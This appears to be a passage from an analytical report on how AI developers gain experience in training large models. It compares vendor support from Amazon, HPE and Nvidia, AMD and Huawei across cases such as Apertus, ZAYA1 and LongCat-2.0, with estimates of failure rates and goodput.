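A tuning customer might carefully select a few thousand training examples, but TII needed trillions of tokens, so it had to build software that could judge web pages without human help. Penedo and colleagues discarded nearly 90% of the documents in a public archive of the web and still had 5 trillion tokens left. A wrong filtering rule can damage the whole model, and a team may not notice until it has spent much of its budget.

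With Tinker, the developer of the original model has already chosen the design. TII chose Falcon's design by training models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 30 to 60 billion tokens, which took from one night to a few days on 32 to 64 A100s. A newcomer can afford such experiments, but it is harder to know which results will hold for a model 100 times the size. Almazrouei and colleagues warn that some behaviour appears only in larger models.

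Mistakes also matter much less in a tuning job. The model already works, most of its parameters stay fixed, and the customer can cheaply start again. The customer never has to decide whether to throw away several days of work by thousands of chips. Thinking Machines handles any hardware faults, so the customer learns nothing from them.

Thinking Machines has moved from tuning other developers' models to training its own. It launched Tinker, which runs on the company's own clusters, in October 2025 and released Inkling nine months later. Its engineers presumably learned something from keeping customers' jobs running, as Voltage Park did from working with Imbue. Axios reports that the company also used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

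### AI agents as cluster operators

HyperPod automates repair with rules that Amazon's engineers wrote. It starts with the least disruptive fix and moves to a more drastic one if that fails. This works when the software detects the fault. The expensive faults are often the ones that no rule covers, such as the hung job at ByteDance.

An AI agent could try to diagnose these problems as an engineer does, by reading logs, comparing machines and running tests. If agents became good at this, experience would be far easier to copy. An experienced engineer can help only a few clusters at a time, but a provider could run the same agent on all its clusters. A logbook like Reflection's, or a guide like Imbue's, would also be more useful to a newcomer whose agent could apply it immediately. Some knowledge that is now tacit would be stored in files, which could be sold or stolen.

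The agent would still need access to the cluster. TII couldn't have used one to track its worst machines, because Amazon hid which machines they were. An agent also can't reseat a cable or supply a spare part. Agents would therefore probably help providers before they helped customers, and would be most useful to a newcomer that controlled its own hardware. They would also need testing on long runs, since an agent that wrongly removes healthy machines or restarts a working job could waste more time than it saves.

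### What customers learn and what they depend on

The three services leave customers with different amounts of work:

| Task | Falcon on SageMaker, 2022–23 | HyperPod with checkpointless training | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty chips | Mostly TII | Amazon | Thinking Machines |
| Restarting the job | TII, using Amazon's tools | Amazon | Thinking Machines |
| Splitting the model across chips | TII | Customer, using Nvidia's software | Thinking Machines |
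| Designing the model | TII | Customer, unless it uses a public model | Developer of the original model |
| Choosing data and judging results | TII | Customer | Customer |

TII's staff learned the most because they had to do the most work themselves, but not all of that experience would be useful elsewhere. The method for mapping a network would work on any cluster, while the launching tool and the storage software were built around Amazon's products. Users also told Nanos and colleagues that it can take several engineers weeks or months to get good performance from Amazon's network, and that finding a fault there means working through four or five layers of software. Those skills are useful mainly to Amazon's customers.

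A HyperPod customer gets better recovery from failures, but its staff get less practice at handling them. If the customer later moves to another cloud, it needs different recovery software, such as TorchFT or TorchPass, and people who can make it work. It can keep training code written for NeMo, because NeMo is Nvidia's software and also runs on other clouds, so it would mainly lose the recovery work that Amazon had been doing.

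Tinker's customers can download their results and run their tuned open-weight models on other machines, so losing access to Tinker wouldn't take away a finished model. A customer could also keep its data, its marking code and its knowledge of what worked. But to train further, it would have to find a similar service or learn to run the job itself. Service bureaus' customers were in much the same position, except that computers were becoming easier to run at that time, while the largest training clusters are now getting bigger and failing more often.

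## Apertus: a public supercomputer helped by its vendors' engineers

When Swiss researchers trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, in 2025, their suppliers' engineers helped them look for faults. This was closer help than TII got from Amazon, which hid most of what it knew about its machines. The researchers used Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). HPE built Alps and its network, and Nvidia supplied the chips.

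Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the work in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. Most of them work at the centre or at the universities behind the model, but three work for HPE and one for Nvidia. They know in detail what went wrong, but they often write "we" without making clear who solved a problem, and they had reason to be polite about the vendors. Other accounts from the Swiss side fill some of the gaps.

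### A scientific centre takes on a language model

Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, four to a server. The GH200 combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, and each can use the other's memory. The centre chose this design in 2020 and received the first chips in January 2024, according to *A Journey to Provide GH200* (Klein, Schulthess and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides by the centre's staff. HPE and Nvidia worked closely with the centre to design Alps, according to Gedenk (2025), so their help began long before the training run.

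The centre had plenty of experience with large scientific simulations, but nobody had trained a language model at this scale on Alps before. Researchers at two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, designed the model, prepared the data and adapted Nvidia's Megatron-LM framework. The centre ran the machine and helped them make their code fast and stable.

The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours. It ran on 2,048 chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens and on 4,096 after that.

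### Faults in the network and the operating system

One fault slowed communication between servers, and the slowdown was worse in larger jobs. Programs on Alps reach the network through libfabric, a free software library. Under one of the network's protocols, a server that needs data sends a small request for it. Libfabric was sending these requests in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so on a busy network they waited in the queue and delayed everything that depended on them. The fix was to send them in a more suitable class.

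A more damaging fault crashed whole servers. For a while, a job on 2,048 chips failed about every two hours, or once per 4,100 chip-hours. SemiAnalysis's cost model assumes one failure per 15,000 chip-hours for a mediocre provider. The cause was a bug in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It was a race condition, which appears only when two operations overlap in the wrong order, and calls from Nvidia's GPU driver could trigger it.

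A fix had existed since April 2022, and its author had sent it from an Nvidia email address. But HPE's operating system for Alps still used a kernel from 2021, and Nvidia's guide to kernel patches for this type of processor didn't list the fix. The centre's staff noticed the same function name in several crash reports, found the patch and added their own version of it to Nvidia's driver.

After that, the job ran for more than six days, or about 313,000 chip-hours, without a server failure. Klein and colleagues estimated that this would shorten training by a month and save about 1 million Swiss francs. A week is a short test, and the kernel patch doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the centre also switched off a faulty driver feature. This feature moved frequently used data into GPU memory, but it flooded certain processor cores with interrupts and slowed any work on them.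 Staff found the affected cores by testing many combinations.

The GH200's shared memory caused another problem. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in spare memory and normally clears them when a program needs the space. On Alps, it sometimes put the copies in GPU memory, and a defect in how the kernel and driver worked together stopped it from reliably removing them. Jobs then ran out of memory on different servers each time, which made the cause hard to find. As a workaround, the system cleared the copies before each job and checked that at least 90% of each GPU's memory was free. Until Nvidia fixed the defect in a later driver, copies could still build up during long jobs.

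### Faults in the compiler, storage and training code

Some jobs crashed as they started. Larger jobs crashed more often, and a large enough job was almost certain to fail. The fault was in Nvidia's runtime compiler, which turns parts of a program into GPU instructions just before they run, though it first appeared to be in the researchers' code. The compiler came in a software bundle that Nvidia maintains for AI developers. The researchers couldn't switch to a newer bundle straight away because their code needed a particular version of PyTorch. A custom bundle with only the compiler replaced kept the jobs running until the researchers could switch.

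A fault that is rare on a few servers can become likely in a large job. Coles and colleagues report that a similar bug, in free software they used after pretraining, had about a 0.6% chance of causing a failure at small scale. If that is the chance for each server, the chance of at least one failure on 256 servers is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 79%, close to the 78% they report. A developer who tests software on a few servers could easily miss such a bug.

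Storage made training speed vary widely between runs with identical settings. Other users' jobs competed for the same storage system, and the training job read many small pieces of data while also writing large checkpoints. Putting the data on flash storage and the checkpoints on hard disks made the speed much steadier. The problem returned with the 8-billion-parameter model, which processes text faster and so reads more data per second, even on fewer servers.

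The remaining fault appeared late in training, when the gradients, which determine how much each update changes the model, began to grow. Megatron-LM was delaying part of the calculation for the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, and removing the delay solved the problem. Coles and colleagues write that the growing gradients destabilised training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention only misleading measurements and say they "assumed" that Megatron-LM was responsible. It isn't clear that anyone confirmed the cause.

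### Who solved the problems

| Fault | Who gets credit for the diagnosis or workaround | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed network requests | The centre and its vendors | HPE corrected libfabric |
| Kernel crashes | The centre | Already in newer Linux kernels |
| File copies in GPU memory | The centre | New Nvidia driver |
| Faulty compiler | Not stated | New Nvidia software bundle |
| Storage contention | Mainly the centre, advising the researchers | New arrangement of data on Alps |
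| Growing gradients | Not stated | Change to the Apertus training set-up |

Coles and colleagues thank unnamed "industry partners" for helping to find the network fault. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on the next version of the model, names HPE as the company that corrected the fault. This is the clearest case of vendor engineers providing knowledge that the centre lacked. HPE designed the network, so it was much better placed to understand how the different classes of traffic behave.

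The kernel crash reflects less well on the vendors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list it among the problems they solved with industry partners, but Klein and colleagues say the centre wrote the patch, though the vendors may have helped in other ways. Nvidia had the necessary knowledge three years earlier, but the centre didn't get it until its staff went looking. The transfer coefficient for this fault was close to zero, even though Nvidia had already solved the problem.

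The slides are more critical than the later joint paper. According to Klein and colleagues, several engineers spent months on problems that newer software had already solved, and HPE's packages did not seem well tested on the GH200. One package contained an instruction for a different type of processor, which broke a tool for checking the network. They concluded that the centre should stop using HPE's operating system. But Coles and colleagues call the vendors' help "instrumental". Both judgements seem fair, since HPE's engineers solved a difficult problem but its old software created avoidable work.

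### How well the run went

On 4,096 chips, Apertus trained at 723 tokens per second per chip. Its scaling efficiency was about 80%, meaning that with the same amount of text in each step, using 128 times as many chips made training about 102 times as fast. The speed works out to about 33% of the chip's theoretical maximum, compared with the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3. The power limit on Alps, which keeps the chips from reaching their maximum, may explain part of the gap.

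Training itself was stable, with no major loss spikes. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint only once because of an invalid loss value, probably after a hardware failure. Jobs ran for up to 48 hours without stopping, according to an abstract for ISC, a supercomputing conference.

None of the accounts gives a goodput figure, but it can be roughly estimated. At 723 tokens per second per chip, the whole run needed about 76 days of pure training, part of it on 2,048 chips. It took about three months, so goodput was a little over 80%. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat on 4,096 chips would realistically take 90 days. Pure training would take only 59 days, which implies goodput of about 65%. Reflection's 77% is within this range, while Meta kept Llama 3's goodput above 90% on four times as many chips.

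The researchers saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full size. They used the Young–Daly formula, which balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a failure:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × MTBF)

They estimate that each save takes a few seconds of the job's time and that the mean time between failures is a few hours. With 5 seconds and 5 hours, the formula gives an interval of about 7 minutes between saves. Saving that often would have recovered about 2% of the job's time, although the extra writing might have slowed the shared storage.

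### How the fixes reached other users

*Libfabric v2.2.0 is released* (Xiong, 2025) announced the version with the network fix on 30 June 2025, before the Apertus campaign had finished. Anyone with the same type of HPE network can download it. The documentation for Isambard, a British supercomputer, recommends the protocol that had the fault. Sigma2's *NCCL on Olivia* says that Norway's Olivia, which also uses GH200 chips, switches the protocol on automatically. Users of these machines can benefit from the fix without knowing there was a problem.

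For a fault like this, θ is close to 1 for everyone who installs the update, including a rival with no HPE contract. Nvidia's new driver and software bundle spread fixes the same way, though nobody says whether the Apertus team's reports prompted them.

The kernel patch shows how this can fail. It had been public for three years, but it didn't help the centre because HPE's operating system was out of date. To use it, the staff had to connect their crashes with an old message on a Linux mailing list. A newcomer with less absorptive capacity might have kept restarting the job every two hours.

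Using published settings also takes some judgement. CSCS publishes the network settings that worked best on Alps across many applications, but warns that some programs may do better with others. One of its settings is eight times as large as the value on Olivia, which has the same type of chip and network. CSCS also switches off one of Nvidia's communication protocols because it is usually slower on this network. Sigma2 warned in May 2026 that the same protocol could corrupt data. A team that copied the Alps settings would have avoided both the slowdown and the corruption, but might have corrupted a training run if it had turned the protocol back on after a speed test.

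### What the centre kept

The centre turned some of its experience into tools. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*, by Schuppli, Mohamed and colleagues, describes a system for vetting nodes, the supercomputing term for servers. Just before a job starts, the system tests each server for problems such as overheating, occupied memory or slow communication, and it can cancel the job if it finds one. It can also send the results to a central record, so that the centre can remove servers that fail repeatedly. TII could not keep such a record on Amazon's cloud.

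Another of the centre's tools combines several measurements into a score that shows less experienced users how hard the GPUs are working. The usual figure, the share of time a GPU is active, can stay high even when the GPU is using only a fraction of its power. The centre is also building catalogues that combine data on temperatures, network traffic, storage and training speed. During the Apertus run, its engineers lost time collecting such data before they could start to explain a sudden slowdown.

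The second project, Apertus 1.5, tested how much experience the centre had kept. Researchers trained the same models further so that they could also understand images and audio. Xu and colleagues report that two network problems were much like earlier ones, so the team solved them faster. In one, speed fell to about a tenth after a restart from a checkpoint. The centre's engineers traced this to a limit in the network software, then added a fix to the shared system and published it. In the other, the team switched on the protocol that HPE had already corrected. Every job also ran the node-vetting tool.

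The second project did not run smoothly, even with experience. A system update broke the connection between servers, and the team spent the first weeks adjusting its software. The main stages of the 70-billion-parameter run on 2,048 chips consisted of 101 job segments over 734 hours, or about one restart every 7 hours. Some restarts happened because other projects needed the machine. Start-up, checkpoints and stalls made the effective training speed about 30% lower than the normal running speed.

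The centre also had repeated trouble with downloads. During the first project, internet providers mistook the researchers' web traffic for an attack, and the centre tightened its rules. During the second, requests to suspicious addresses got one of the centre's shared internet addresses blacklisted, and the team had to build a better filter.

The researchers' hardest lessons concerned the model itself. They threw away the first stage of the new 8-billion-parameter run because they had doubled the peak learning rate and accidentally left out important English, mathematics and programming data. They had chosen the higher rate because it did better in small experiments, and had missed the data because the files were scattered across personal folders. In the original 70-billion-parameter run, the learning rate was probably too low. They had also tried a less precise number format that raised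 speed by 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply and they had to go back. That experiment used about a day of training at full size. Nothing in the accounts suggests that HPE or Nvidia advised on any of these decisions.

### What the vendors' help was worth

The Apertus case is good evidence that vendor engineers can help a capable first-timer with problems in the vendor's own products, especially when a fault involves several layers of software. It also suggests that the customer has to be capable. The centre's staff could narrow a slowdown to particular processor cores and write a kernel patch, so they had specific findings to discuss with HPE and Nvidia. A company that could only report that its job had crashed would probably have got less help from the same engineers.

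The case can't show how much the help was worth overall, because nobody trained Apertus on the same machine without it. The projected saving of a month comes mostly from the centre's own repairs. None of the accounts gives the hours the vendors' engineers worked or the price, so the help can't be compared with hiring more staff. The centre might have found the network fault alone, since libfabric's code is public, but that could have taken much longer.

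HPE and Nvidia also had an unusually strong reason to help, because Alps was a prominent early GH200 system and each fault they fixed could help them keep other customers. An ordinary buyer of a few hundred chips probably won't get the same attention. Many developers also already knew the GH200's GPU design and software. A vendor with a less mature platform may be learning to train large models at the same time as its customer.

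## AMD with Zyphra, Huawei with DeepSeek: help from vendors who were still learning

By 2025, far fewer companies had trained large models on AI chips from AMD and Huawei than on Nvidia's, so these two vendors had less operating experience to sell. That year, the American start-up Zyphra trained a small language model on AMD's chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model that was probably much larger on Huawei's chips, although Huawei sent engineers to help. Less than a year after that report, another Chinese company had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

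### What AMD and IBM supplied

Zyphra released its model ZAYA1 in November 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parts and uses about 760 million of its 8.3 billion parameters. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes ZAYA1's training as the first large-scale pretraining of such a model on AMD hardware alone. AMD made both the MI300X chips and the Pollara cards that connect the servers, and the cluster was in IBM's cloud.

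Fourteen of the paper's 21 authors work for Zyphra, four for IBM and three for AMD. They conclude that AMD's platform is ready for frontier-scale training, but some of their employers help to sell it, and ZAYA1 is far below that scale. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, ZAYA1's core pretraining on 12 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1% of what the larger Apertus model needed.

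AMD supplied libraries for matrix multiplication and communication, and tools for tuning them. Zyphra also took monitoring tools and some kernels (small programs that run on the chip) from Primus, AMD's own training framework. IBM put the cluster together at short notice and worked closely with Zyphra on running it. The acknowledgements include thanks to AMD's staff for continuing support, but no description of what they did.

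Zyphra built its training software from Nvidia's free Megatron-LM framework. A basic version mostly worked on AMD's chips straight away, and Anthony and colleagues describe the conversion as broadly straightforward. So Zyphra used some of Nvidia's published experience without buying Nvidia's chips.

### What Zyphra built itself

Making the training fast took more work. For example, Zyphra wrote its own version of the routine that rescales the numbers passing through each layer of the model, because Nvidia's ran poorly after a simple conversion to AMD's software.

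Zyphra also wrote kernels for Muon, a fairly new method for calculating updates to the model. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which always gives a symmetric result. Zyphra's kernel calculates one half of the result and copies it to the other, avoiding about half the arithmetic. The same trick would help on Nvidia's chips, so Zyphra's choice of Muon explains this work as much as any weakness in AMD's software does.

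The model's dimensions also had to suit the chip. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the training time, and its speed depends heavily on the shapes of the matrices. Zyphra tested many shapes on the MI300X, recorded the fastest AMD routine for each in a lookup table, and then rounded the model's dimensions to sizes that ran well. A single multiplication had to involve about 200 billion operations for the chip to reach its top speed. A developer has to repeat these tests for every new type of chip. Quentin Anthony, the paper's first author, had co-written a 2024 paper on fitting models to hardware, so Zyphra started with knowledge that most newcomers lack.

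AMD's links between chips needed a different approach from Nvidia's. A switch connects the chips in an Nvidia server, so any two of them can communicate at full speed. In the AMD server, each pair of chips has a separate link that carries 64 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth available to each chip is

bandwidth = (n − 1) × 64 GB/s

where n is the number of chips taking part. With all eight chips it is 448 GB/s, but with two it is only 64. Most AI software assumes that there is a switch. A team that copied a typical Nvidia set-up and split its model between two chips would therefore get a seventh of the bandwidth it could have had. Zyphra's first rule was to divide work across all eight chips or not at all, although it later used pairs of chips when training on longer documents.

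Each AMD MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a complete copy of ZAYA1's parameters, so Zyphra didn't have to split the model during its main pretraining. TII, by contrast, had to divide Falcon-180B across 64 chips. Because Zyphra didn't split the model, training ZAYA1 didn't test AMD's chips and network on the kind of communication that much larger models require.

The next report, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), didn't close this gap. It describes a reasoning model of the same size that matches or beats a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Zyphra used AMD hardware for pretraining and for the later stages that taught the model from long documents and worked examples. Washbourne and colleagues don't claim they used it for the final stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They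 leave substantially larger models, and other ways of dividing them across chips, to future work.

### Aegis and the weekly loss spikes

Zyphra also built a recovery system called Aegis, which regularly checks the run's logs and monitoring data for signs of failure. When it finds one, it gathers evidence about the cause, then chooses and carries out a series of repairs. If a chip hangs or reports a memory fault, for example, Aegis picks another machine, restarts the run and sends the broken machine back to IBM. It can create, restart or delete machines through IBM's cloud controls without waiting for a person, whereas TII had much less control on Amazon's cloud.

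With AMD's network cards, many different faults produced the same error message. The fix might be to restart the card or one of its ports, or to have someone clean or replace the part that connects the card to the cable. Zyphra wrote scripts to find the faulty card and correct common errors in its settings.

Links also regularly reset themselves, stopping the whole run for 60 to 200 seconds. The job could crash if the software timed out during a reset, so Zyphra lengthened the timeout. However, a job that has really hung may now go unnoticed for longer.

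About once a week, the loss jumped. Aegis restarted the run automatically, and the loss returned to its earlier course. Zyphra eventually traced these spikes to a single faulty GPU that was silently corrupting data.

The K2 team's spikes had kept coming back at nearly the same step after a restart, which suggests a problem with the model or its data. Zyphra's went away after a restart, as expected if an occasional hardware fault caused them. A more experienced operator might have found the bad chip before the run started, but even ByteDance's engineers had difficulty locating such faults. Automatic restarts limited the damage but also made it possible to keep training with a bad chip, and corruption too small to cause a spike could have gone unnoticed.

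Aegis can fix only problems that Zyphra has seen before. A person still has to solve each new kind of failure and then add the solution to the system's list of responses. That list contains much of what Zyphra has learned about running AMD's hardware, in a form that another company could buy or copy.

### Who taught whom

AMD presumably knew its chips better than Zyphra did, and Zyphra built on AMD's libraries. But Zyphra seems to have taught AMD more about how the platform behaves in a long training run than AMD taught Zyphra. Anthony and colleagues believe nobody had published measurements of the Pollara network at this scale before. Even if AMD had taken such measurements itself, Zyphra still needed to take its own.

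Zyphra published its measurements, its rules for sizing models, descriptions of its kernels and a list of common faults and their fixes. AMD can use these to help its next customer, and so can anyone else with the same chips. Voltage Park learned from Imbue in a similar way, although Zyphra shared its lessons more widely. The paper doesn't say which company solved each problem, so AMD's engineers may have contributed more than the paper shows.

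ZAYA1 is good evidence that a capable customer can succeed with a vendor that has little training experience, but weaker evidence that the vendor's help made the difference. In the formula for bought experience, the transfer coefficient θ multiplies the supplier's experience, so θ has little effect when the supplier has little experience. If a newcomer and its vendor have each done one comparable run, the newcomer has only two effective runs even with θ = 1, and its cost falls by 20% on the learning curve used earlier.

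### Huawei's engineers at DeepSeek

DeepSeek was an experienced customer whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Chinese officials then encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. In August, the *Financial Times* article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* reported that Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help develop its next model, R2, but that DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend.

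The newspaper cited two unnamed people for the engineers' visit and the failure. Three sources described the official encouragement and DeepSeek's decision to train on Nvidia's chips and use Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Later articles mostly repeat the same story, so they don't independently confirm it. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* differs in one detail, placing the engineers at DeepSeek's data centres.

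The cause of the failure is less certain. Industry insiders told the *Financial Times* that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections between chips and inferior software. They were talking about Chinese chips in general, so these problems may not all have affected R2. It's also unclear what "successful" meant. A run might have crashed repeatedly, produced a bad model or been too slow to be worth finishing, and better support would help with some of these problems more than others.

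Another possible cause is the number format. DeepSeek trained its V3 models with 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* points out that Huawei's best chip in 2025, the 910C, didn't natively support this format. If DeepSeek planned to train R2 the same way, it would have had to change its training method to suit Ascend. DeepSeek said it chose the format of V3.1, released that August, for the next generation of Chinese chips.

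The failure delayed R2 beyond its planned release in May. DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia's chips, for which Nvidia had also given it technical support. It kept working with Huawei on inference, where faults do less damage.

Lack of absorptive capacity is an unlikely explanation, since DeepSeek knew more about training large models than almost any other customer Huawei could have had. But much of its experience was with Nvidia's hardware. A company that changes vendors has to assume that its own experience, like the supplier's, will be less useful than it seems.

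Huawei wasn't a complete beginner either. In spring 2025, its researchers reported training two large Pangu models on Ascend: a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips, and a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000. So Huawei probably had relevant experience but couldn't pass enough of it to DeepSeek in a few months. Huawei could adapt Pangu and its software to each other, but when helping DeepSeek, its engineers presumably had to make the software work with a model they hadn't designed.

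Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that it was only a matter of time before it caught up.

### Later training on Chinese chips

The next successes were with smaller models. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters. A Zhipu job advert describes it as "trained entirely on domestic chips". Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) quote the advert in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* and estimate that GLM-Image is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest models. Their best guess in June was that Chinese companies often used domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models.

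Six days later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of which are active for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's official description, reports that the model trained on more than 35 trillion tokens without going back to an earlier checkpoint. The company said it used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes LongCat-2.0 as the largest model yet trained fully on Chinese-made chips.

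LongCat-2.0's pretraining needed about 10²⁵ operations by the six-operations estimate, roughly 180 times as many as ZAYA1's. It is therefore much stronger evidence that a less established platform can support a large run.

Meituan's description doesn't name the chip maker or mention any help from one. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical account that Tabbit labels unverified, says users suspect Huawei's 910C because Meituan thanks the developers of Huawei's communication library. Tabbit also describes "supernodes" of up to 48 machines with fast links between them. If each machine has eight chips, a full supernode has 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. So Huawei is the most likely supplier, but this is an inference.

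The run may have been stable but inefficient. Meituan says that pretraining took "millions" of chip-days. Even if it took only two million, each chip averaged about 58 trillion operations per second. TII had reached 166 trillion on Nvidia's A100 in 2022, though in a speed test on a model that is easier to run efficiently. Still, Meituan seems to have made up for low speed per chip by using a very large number of chips.

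DeepSeek's next flagship, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came out in April 2026 and also has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record*, it relied less on Chinese chips than LongCat-2.0 did. LongCat-2.0 is therefore clearer evidence of progress in training on Chinese chips than DeepSeek's return to the Ascend platform.

Another group has shown that Ascend can handle further training of the same model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The institute trained the model to better solve planning problems, such as scheduling and transport, and its average test score rose from 70% to 77%. This training updated all of the model's parameters, so it was much more demanding than training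 a small add-on with Tinker, but it used far less text than pretraining.

| Model | Work on Chinese chips | Scale | Vendor help on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Failed training attempts on Ascend | Unclear | Huawei engineers on site |
| Pangu, 2025 | Pretraining on Ascend | 135 billion parameters on 8,192 chips; 718 billion on about 6,000 | Huawei's own project |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | All training | 16 billion parameters | None in the job advert |
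| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Limited use | 1.6 trillion parameters | Unclear |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | All training | 1.6 trillion parameters, about 50,000 chips | None in Meituan's description |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted by the Shenzhen institute, July 2026 | Post-training on Ascend 910C | 1.6 trillion parameters | Unclear; work began from open-source recipes |

These projects haven't persuaded most leading Chinese developers to switch. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from a Shanghai AI conference in July, reports that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia hardware abroad. It also says that Zhipu had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 language model on Ascend, but doesn't give the scale or say whether this included pretraining.

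### New hardware or accumulated experience

If LongCat-2.0 used Huawei's chips, better hardware probably doesn't explain its success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes the 910C as Huawei's most capable chip of 2025. The first version of its successor, the 950, entered mass production in early 2026, but it has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, and Huawei designed it mainly for part of the inference process. The version with faster memory was due in the last quarter of 2026, months after LongCat-2.0 came out. The Shenzhen team certainly used the older 910C.

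Better connections between chips are a more plausible part of the hardware explanation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 chips with a fast network. Mixture-of-experts models constantly move tokens between chips, so a slow network can leave the chips idle. In the Shenzhen team's initial tests on CloudMatrix, this traffic took less than 8% of the measured time. Meituan's supernodes raised its pretraining speed by about 30%, according to Tabbit's summary. That would be a useful gain, but engineers have achieved much larger ones by changing the software.

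The Shenzhen team began with open-source recipes for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend. The recipes reached only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. The team raised this to 34.22% without changing the hardware. For comparison, Apertus reached about 33% on Nvidia's chips.

Communication had taken up 52% of the measured time at the start. The biggest delay came from combining partial results across chips, followed by passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. The model's attention mechanism, which decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one, was another problem. DeepSeek's version saves work by looking at only some of the tokens, but on Ascend the chips spent most of the attention time finding and moving data while their calculating units sat largely idle. The team changed how it divided the model, moved some work between the AI chips and ordinary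 processors, and rewrote the slow kernels.

Zhou and She (2026), in *From chips to systems*, report a similar improvement on an earlier Huawei cluster, which Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek launched in October 2023. Engineering work raised its training efficiency from about 30% of that of a similar-sized Nvidia cluster to between 84% and 93%, though Zhou and She don't name their source. The gain is about threefold, as in Shenzhen. By comparison, Huawei plans to roughly double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations.

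Better software and accumulated experience partly overlap as explanations, because software is one of the main ways a vendor stores what it has learned. But if better software were enough, a new customer should have been able to install Huawei's and get good results. The low starting speed in Shenzhen suggests that customers still had to do much of the work. This may be a harsh test, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only a few months old and has an unusual design. Even Nvidia's customers often need new kernels for a new kind of model.

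The customers' own experience also mattered. A company without Meituan's background could have rented the same 50,000 chips and failed. Meituan had already trained the 560-billion-parameter model described in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), and had developed its own methods for keeping that training stable and detecting silent data corruption. According to Tabbit's summary, LongCat-2.0's system could also detect corrupted numbers, isolate failed network links and test repaired links before using them again.

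It is hard to say how much Huawei's experience contributed, because DeepSeek, Meituan and the Shenzhen institute trained different models with different teams, and perhaps on different systems. Meituan may simply have accepted a speed that DeepSeek would have rejected. The evidence suggests that better engineering helped more than new chips and that customers did much of that engineering, but it doesn't show that Huawei's support teams became much better at helping outsiders.

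AI may also reduce how much human experience a new platform requires. The Shenzhen team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites kernels for Ascend and tests their speed. It works with a mathematical solver that helps choose how to divide each calculation into pieces that fit the chip. Agents may be less help in learning how a cluster fails after a month under load, because someone still has to run a large job for that long.

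### The vendor's own learning curve

A vendor's help becomes more useful as the vendor learns from its customers' training runs. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to its work with leading AI companies. These companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes, so later customers start with better software. Huawei could benefit from the same process, but Epoch AI thinks the process is only beginning and Huawei's software is still years behind.

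A small addition to the formula for bought experience shows how this might work. Let S be the vendor's experience, R the number of runs its customers have done, and φ the share of their experience that reaches the vendor. Then

S = vendor's own runs + φ · R

and a buyer's effective experience is still its own runs plus θ · S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has done one run itself, φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.3. The first customer, with one run of its own, has 1.3 effective runs and a cost of 0.92 of the first-run level. After ten customers have each done one run, S has grown to 6. The next customer, also with one run, has 2.8 effective runs and a cost of 0.72. Its contract and the quality of its support may be exactly the same.

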